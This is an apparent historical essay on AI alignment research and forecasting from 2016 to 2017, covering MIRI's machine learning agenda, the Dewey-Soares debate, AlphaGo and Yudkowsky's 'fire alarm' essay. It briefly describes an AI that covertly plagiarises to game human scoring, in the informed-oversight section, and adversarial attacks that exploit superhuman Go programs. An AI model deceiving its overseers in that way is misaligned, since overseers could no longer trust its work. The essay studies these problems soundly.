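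The team chose eight problems. One was how to make a system detect when its training examples don't determine the right answer. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, illustrates this with an old parable about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A safer system would detect that both rules fit the examples and request help when shown an American tank in sunshine.

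A method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning does this in simple cases. The learner keeps a set H of hypotheses that fit all the labeled examples so far, each of which assigns a probability h(x) to the label of a new example x. If all the hypotheses agree to within a small margin ε, the learner outputs an answer. Otherwise it outputs "don't know" and a person supplies the label. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, each giving a definite yes or no, and the person never makes a mistake. The learner outputs "don't know" only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so each label the person supplies eliminates at least one. The learner therefore outputs "don't know" at most nine times, and it never gives a wrong answer.

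But this works only if the true rule is among the ten. Efficient versions also existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones, and not for anything like the possible settings of a deep network. Taylor tried to relax the first condition. She let the system start with the wrong probabilities Q, as long as Q gave every possible labelling f at least a fixed fraction of its true probability P:

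Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

With k = 100, for instance, a labelling whose true probability is 50% must be assigned a probability of at least 0.5%. Early results suggested that under this condition a system could do well while avoiding catastrophic errors in some settings, but they were far from a guarantee about deep networks.

A second problem, informed oversight, looks more familiar today. Suppose a person trains an AI to write stories by scoring each one. The AI might copy an obscure novel and change the wording, and the person might never find out, even if they are more intelligent than the AI, because copying can be much easier than detecting a copy. Paul Christiano, who had contributed many of the programme's initial ideas, suggested training the AI to produce a report alongside each story, such as a list of the works it drew on. The report would have to be informative even when that lowered the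 story's score. Taylor and her co-authors did not know what such a report should contain in general, since the AI might misbehave in a way nobody had thought to ask about.

### Why the programme faded

The programme made little progress. Taylor later said that she had officially led it but mostly worked on other things, and that her most concrete results, on ambiguous examples, looked like a dead end. The team had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition about how to solve them. It was often unclear what a solution would look like, whereas in agent foundations a researcher could usually recognise a good theorem. Taylor also preferred theory to experiment, and theory alone wasn't enough to solve these problems.

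MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had both left. In its *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI said it had cut back the programme because the problems seemed less tractable than its other work, though still highly important.

In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's leaders reported that senior staff now expected AGI somewhat sooner. They cited growing funding, the open pursuit of AGI by leading laboratories, and AlphaGo's success without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI's researchers on average gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, though they still gave medium-to-high probability to its arriving later. Expecting AGI sooner also led MIRI to give more weight to scenarios in which AGI shares features with current machine learning.

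MIRI took deep learning more seriously as a route to AGI in the same year that it did less of the work designed for that case. These were compatible because MIRI's staff saw the machine learning programme as preparation for a bad scenario, with little time left and AI no better understood than it was then. They were pessimistic about aligning such systems at all without more principled methods. In 2017, MIRI began new research that relied more on programming and experiments, and it kept much of this private, partly for fear of speeding up AGI. Agent foundations remained a major focus for some years, until MIRI disbanded that team too, as Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

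### Researchers who planned around known methods

Other researchers planned more around the AI that already existed. In June 2016, Karnofsky's three advisers, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Christiano and two others. They looked for problems that could be studied in current machine learning systems and would probably still matter in stronger ones. One was how a reinforcement learning agent can explore an unfamiliar environment without doing damage while it is still learning what is dangerous. Taylor and her colleagues listed some of the same problems but described their own topics as broader and less well explored.

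In November 2016, Christiano argued for working on "prosaic" AI alignment. He thought people might build AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. If so, researchers could start working on aligning such systems immediately. Karnofsky had allowed for up to three more breakthroughs, while Christiano wanted a plan that would work if there were none. MIRI's staff did not see their machine learning programme as prosaic alignment work.

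Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to spend on each approach. Daniel Dewey, who led its technical safety work, published his assessment of MIRI's highly reliable agent design (HRAD) in 2017. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that a powerful AI nobody understood would be very worrying. But he gave only about a 25% chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI, and much of that came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like current machine learning. He could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. Someone might in theory describe a neural network as an approximation to some ideal reasoner, but the description might reveal nothing about how the network would fail.

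Dewey also noted how few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own advisers, to review MIRI papers, and they were mostly unenthusiastic. He took seriously the idea that MIRI's unusual style had put them off, because few philosophers had taken up its decision theory either, even though he believed it was good philosophy. But the reviewers seemed to understand the papers, and researchers had shown more interest in other topics MIRI proposed.

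Dewey was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, above all training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He drew on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a rough understanding of people to know that they don't want it to kill them, and that an AI that starts out roughly right will ask questions and accept correction, and so improve. Dewey also expected at least some serious problems to show up early, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Overall, he put the chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help at about 10%.

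Soares replied that MIRI did not expect AGI to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely stop the system from working, or leave it so obviously misaligned that nobody would deploy it. He worried more about small early design choices that are very hard to undo. His example was how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that still caused security holes. He also thought Dewey underrated theory, and pointed to how useful Bayesian ideas had been in machine learning. He doubted that developers could work out at the last minute how a system handled logical uncertainty.

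Dewey was closer to right about applicability. Developers trained today's leading models on human writing and judgements, and agent foundations played little part in the models' design. It is much less clear whether learning from people is enough. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano himself now thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

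Open Philanthropy's grants only loosely reflected Dewey's doubts. He had been ambivalent about funding an expansion of MIRI's HRAD work, because hardly anyone else would fund the work but it did little to draw machine learning researchers into safety. In October 2017, the foundation awarded MIRI $3.75 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The previous year's grant was $500,000.

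### The twenty-year forecast after ten years

Karnofsky's deadline of 2036 is still a decade away, but his 10% now looks low. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress down. By then, a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the best humans in the world without AI. A few months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely thanks to AI.

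Ege Erdil, who used to help run the forecasting group Epoch AI, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, though in an earlier interview with Patel he had expected AGI to take another three decades. Full automation is also a higher bar than Karnofsky's, which was only about half of the world's jobs or wages. So even Erdil would probably put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 well above 10%, which is consistent with Karnofsky's forecast of "at least" 10%.

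Karnofsky's guess about one to three breakthroughs is harder to score because he never said how to count them. The best candidate is next-word prediction on huge amounts of text, because it dealt with the obstacle he had named. The network predicts what comes next in a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The transformer, a network design from 2017 that lets each word draw directly on the other words around it, made this practical on a huge scale. It is harder to call the transformer comparable to deep learning, since it is one kind of deep network. Reinforcement learning now trains models to reason through long problems, but it was already being used to play Atari games in 2015. One could count three breakthroughs, or one, or none if all of this is simply deep learning continued.

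Charlie O'Neill, who works on training models, gives a reason to count many more. In a discussion that 张 summarised in Chinese in *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI [recursive self-improvement]?"), he compares AI progress to Moore's law, a smooth curve that depended on countless separate inventions. That sounds a lot like Hanson's view, but many of the inventions since 2016 improved the same general-purpose models and so raised their performance on many tasks at once, which Hanson had thought unlikely.

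## 2016–2017: Yudkowsky on AlphaGo and on waiting for a warning sign

In January 2016, while Karnofsky was still working on his forecast, DeepMind announced that a program called AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. Yudkowsky, who had expected little of neural networks before 2012, called the win a sign that AGI might be close. By the end of 2017 he was arguing that people would never all agree that it was time to act, however strong the sign.

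### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. With about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had managed to write a good formula for Go.

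Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described how AlphaGo learned to score positions instead. A "policy network" first learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions, and got 57% right, up from the previous record of 44%. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, with training favouring the moves that led to wins, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, a "value network" learned to estimate who would win from a position. At first it memorised the results of human games, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. Silver and colleagues fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

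During a match, AlphaGo ran many simulated games from the current position. At each turn within a simulation, it chose the move a with the highest value of (in simplified form)

Q(a) + c · P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is how often the program has tried it, and c sets how much the program explores. If c = 1, a move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and nine tries scores 0.54. Another with Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and one try scores 0.60, so the program tries the second move next, even though its results so far are worse. At the end of each branch, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing out the rest of the game, and used that average to update Q for the moves on that branch. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

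In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match. Counting informal games, it won eight of the ten they played. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

The networks were strong even without the simulations. The self-play policy network, choosing moves directly, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the best open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. In *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Stuart Russell said this strength without search was perhaps more impressive than the first win over Lee.

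### Yudkowsky's posts of 2016

Yudkowsky posted his reaction on Facebook on 27 January, the day DeepMind published the Fan Hui result. People sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained before AGI. He wrote that this result was one, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 or self-driving cars. He had already told people privately that he would treat a sharp jump in Go ability by a neural algorithm as a warning.

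Yudkowsky inferred that "human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and that current algorithms had begun to capture some of its foundations. People play Go largely by intuition, using a cortex that never evolved for it. If a trained network could do the same, and a single design could also learn dozens of Atari games, then the cortex's general learning ability might be fairly easy to reproduce. This brought Yudkowsky closer to Cannell's view of the brain, and some way from his own 2002 picture of many specialised processes. He now accepted that deep learning's results made AGI look nearer. But he did not conclude that deep learning "in particular" would be the final algorithm, or accept that deep learning plus a few more ideas would produce AGI.

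A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that the argument "proves too much". Chess players use the same cortex as Go players, so in 1997 someone could have said that Deep Blue's search had captured a foundation of intelligence and that the rest was engineering. This is a good objection to reasoning from Go alone, but by 2016 deep learning had also transformed vision and speech recognition, while Deep Blue's methods had done nothing comparable outside games.

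Ilya Shpitser, one of the few regular commenters who worked in machine learning, thought AlphaGo should shift people's timelines only slightly. He worried that forum members were changing their minds because Yudkowsky had. Others replied that the argument itself had persuaded them. In another thread, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a commenter thought Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. MIRI announced its machine learning programme two months later.

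Yudkowsky still didn't admire the methods. On 14 September 2016, he wrote that it was amazing neural networks worked at all, and terrifying that people could use so much GPU power that their training methods worked. He compared AlphaGo to "a trillion spiders with the intelligence of earthworms" building nuclear weapons out of tissue paper. The success seems to have frightened him because, if crude methods could get this far on hardware alone, better ones might go much further on the same machines. That reason doesn't depend on deep learning being the right way to build a mind.

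### One insight, one company, and a bug

During the Lee match, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, drew a lesson about how fast AI might advance. He wrote that DeepMind had one big insight and jumped far ahead of its competitors. It didn't trade components with other Go companies, and it reused little of their detailed work beyond the well-known search method. Only five months separated the Fan Hui match from the Lee match, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first human visitor to overpopulation in that time. He was referring to the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

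Yudkowsky also argued that people can misread superhuman play. AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning, and a win by half a point was as good as any other, so professionals saw even positions, or mistakes, where the program was already winning. He argued that if a person thinks move X is best and a much stronger program plays Y, the person should conclude that they misjudged the moves.

Then Lee won the fourth game, after AlphaGo played some moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a correction to the post, saying that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He wrote that machines might be better than people in most respects, but still have flaws that a person can find and exploit, for longer than he had thought. He admitted that MIRI had not thought much about such systems. He still expected debugged, unambiguously superhuman Go programs within a few years.

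The correction was better than the original post. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that, like AlphaGo, combines neural networks with search. Its best-known attack involves a group of stones that forms a loop, and KataGo doesn't detect that the loop is in danger until it is too late. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to beat several superhuman programs this way without a computer's help.

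KataGo's developer then trained it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. The extra training helped, since attackers had won more often without it. But eight years after the Lee match, a leading Go program still had a flaw that no strong human player would have. "If you think you see a mistake, you are wrong" is good advice for most of AlphaGo's moves but a dangerous general rule for judging capable AI.

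### Was AlphaGo a decade ahead of trend?

In January, Yudkowsky wrote that the Fan Hui result was at least a decade ahead of trend. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away, and Google DeepMind still calls the victory over Lee "a decade ahead of its time". AlphaGo was probably less early than that. Bostrom's projection of "about a decade" pointed to 2022 if he was counting from the programs of 2012, or 2024 if he was counting from his book's publication, which would make AlphaGo six to eight years early.

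AlphaGo's results against other programs lead to a similar estimate. One free stone at the start of a game makes up for roughly one amateur rank. AlphaGo on a single machine gave Crazy Stone, its strongest rival, four free stones and still won 77% of the games, which adds about one rank to the four. A version running on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games, which adds about one more. The total is about six ranks, or about six years of progress at the earlier rate of about one rank a year.

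Some of this lead came from spending. The single-machine version used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics chips, while the larger one used 1,202 and 176. Karnofsky thought it was debatable whether AlphaGo should count as surprising, given the unusual investment and hardware. Comparing the two versions supports him only in part, because the extra machines added about one rank out of six. The cost of the research staff is harder to account for.

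The Fan Hui result surprised forecasters, but not by a decade. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the odds that a program would beat a professional in 2016 were already 30% before the news, and they rose to 90% after it. By the eve of the Lee match, forecasts on Metaculus and a similar site, Good Judgment Open, both put AlphaGo's chances at about 65%. Yudkowsky later recalled that "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, had said about 20%, and that he had bet on Lee along with them. When another forum user challenged the number, Yudkowsky answered that he meant superforecasters in particular, not everyone on these sites. Whichever figure is right, he was still underestimating AlphaGo six weeks after he called the Fan Hui result a sign that timelines might be short.

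### Hanson's reply and AlphaGo Zero

Hanson answered the March post on his blog with much the same argument he made to Open Philanthropy. He agreed that a small team can sometimes make a sudden advance in one product. But AGI, he said, would need to be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, a range closer to that of a whole nation. He saw a Go program as an ordinary product, so he thought a jump in Go was little evidence about AGI. If AI software was different, Hanson wanted to see a data set of software projects that showed it.

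In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength after three days of training without human games. A single network guided the search, and the program trained that network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game. As the network improved, it made the search stronger, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) reprinted Yudkowsky's reaction. Hanson doubted a hard takeoff, or "foom", and had argued that accumulated knowledge matters more than a system's basic design. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky also thought the speed of the change was significant, because in two years, with no AI improving itself, programs had gone from never seriously threatening professionals to being far better than any professional.

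Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He explained that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. That explanation is consistent, but it is generous to himself, given that he lost the bet. Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because the rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games and know for certain who won each one. Yudkowsky answered that people had needed centuries to learn the same closed game.

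Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple tools that are superhuman at many specific tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most real problems still needed complicated combinations of tools, so finding another simple one did not show that a few would be enough. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing such a combination. Another, who leaned towards Hanson, said he would change his mind if AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

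Language models have since made a lot of progress towards meeting that test. Yudkowsky's picture of one company leaping far ahead has been less accurate, because several rivals have built comparable models.

### "There's No Fire Alarm"

On 13 October 2017, a few days before the AlphaGo Zero post, Yudkowsky published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He aimed it at people who thought AGI was still too far off for safety work to be useful and that they could start once AGI was clearly approaching.

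He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five failed to report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students reported it 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Each person stayed calm to avoid looking foolish, which reassured everyone else.

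A fire alarm solves this problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. There would be signs that AGI was coming, but people would always be able to argue about what those signs meant.

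One reason was that even inventors often can't tell how close they are. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most people know less than the inventors do. The date of a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge anyone has, whereas a typical researcher judges it by what they personally know how to do. (Two famous misjudgements don't show how often this happens, and Yudkowsky accepted that many predictions of "fifty years" had been right.)

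He also doubted that experts based their long timelines on any real model. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Programs were getting 50–60% of these right, and the researcher was confident they would not reach 80–90%. A few months later, a new result reached about 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. Yudkowsky thought the panel's hesitation showed how little they could rule out.

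His other evidence was a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, asked the same question about every *occupation*, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were saying whatever sounded respectable.

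Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo as a possible warning sign. "Not that the method scales to AGI, obviously", he wrote, but AlphaGo looked like the product of fairly general techniques applied to Go, whereas Deep Blue had not looked general in this way. He concluded that existing techniques would go further towards generality than expected. Across a thousand Earths, he wrote, a computer Go champion might reliably appear ten years before AGI, but nobody could know that.

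Yudkowsky's "obviously" was too strong. He was right that AlphaGo's method would not be enough alone, but it turned out to matter more than that sentence suggests. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that the latest Gemini models use some of AlphaGo's techniques, and that its search and planning methods, combined with other things, will be critical for AGI. As DeepMind's chief executive, he has an interest in AlphaGo's legacy. Still, AlphaGo did rely on reinforcement learning, which is now used to train models to reason.

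### Replies to the essay

Sarah Constantin, a writer and researcher who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, replied point by point on LessWrong. She agreed that useful safety research was already possible and did not really dispute the claim about fire alarms, but she distrusted the idea that people *ought* to feel urgency. She granted that a secret project might be close to AGI, but thought that seeing no sign of one was still some evidence against it.

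One commenter offered a simpler explanation of the survey answers. The researchers who got the occupations question had first given dates for several particular jobs, and then for a job they thought would be automated especially late. To be consistent, they had to give an even later date for "all occupations". Another commenter confirmed this from the survey's published details. The answers still depended heavily on how the question was asked, but that is poor evidence that the researchers were trying to sound respectable.

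Another reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the 1 comes up, so someone can reason well and still be badly surprised. The comparison fits Yudkowsky's claim that people would probably remain in much the same state of uncertainty "until very near the end". But it holds only if the chance is the same on every roll. If there are clues that AGI is getting closer, a good forecaster should expect a shorter wait as they accumulate, and Yudkowsky had treated AlphaGo as such a clue.

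People respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so one suggestion was that the community might choose some milestones in advance and practise responding to them. Yudkowsky's own advice to anyone planning to work on alignment later was to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could and to publish it, so that they would not just get used to saying "later".

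### The essay nine years on

Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI became able to hold such conversations years ago, and earlier on the way to AGI than he seems to have expected. Elsewhere in the essay he treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as already an AGI. A reader later asked whether this meant ChatGPT was an AGI. By most definitions it wasn't, because it could talk well long before it could do most people's work.

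Later events have also gone against the sceptics on the point about papers. In October 2026, Retraction Watch ("OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...") reported on papers by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error. Mathematics isn't computer science, but anyone who was waiting for AI to write original technical papers has now seen it happen.

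It has not worked as a fire alarm, although many people now act as if they had heard one. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. But when Amodei put forward a plan for legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted to shape the rules for their own benefit.

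People can now call for a slowdown without looking foolish, at least inside the industry, but they still don't agree on what the evidence means. Yudkowsky predicted this disagreement but was wrong about who would be on which side. He had expected the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles telling everyone else not to worry.
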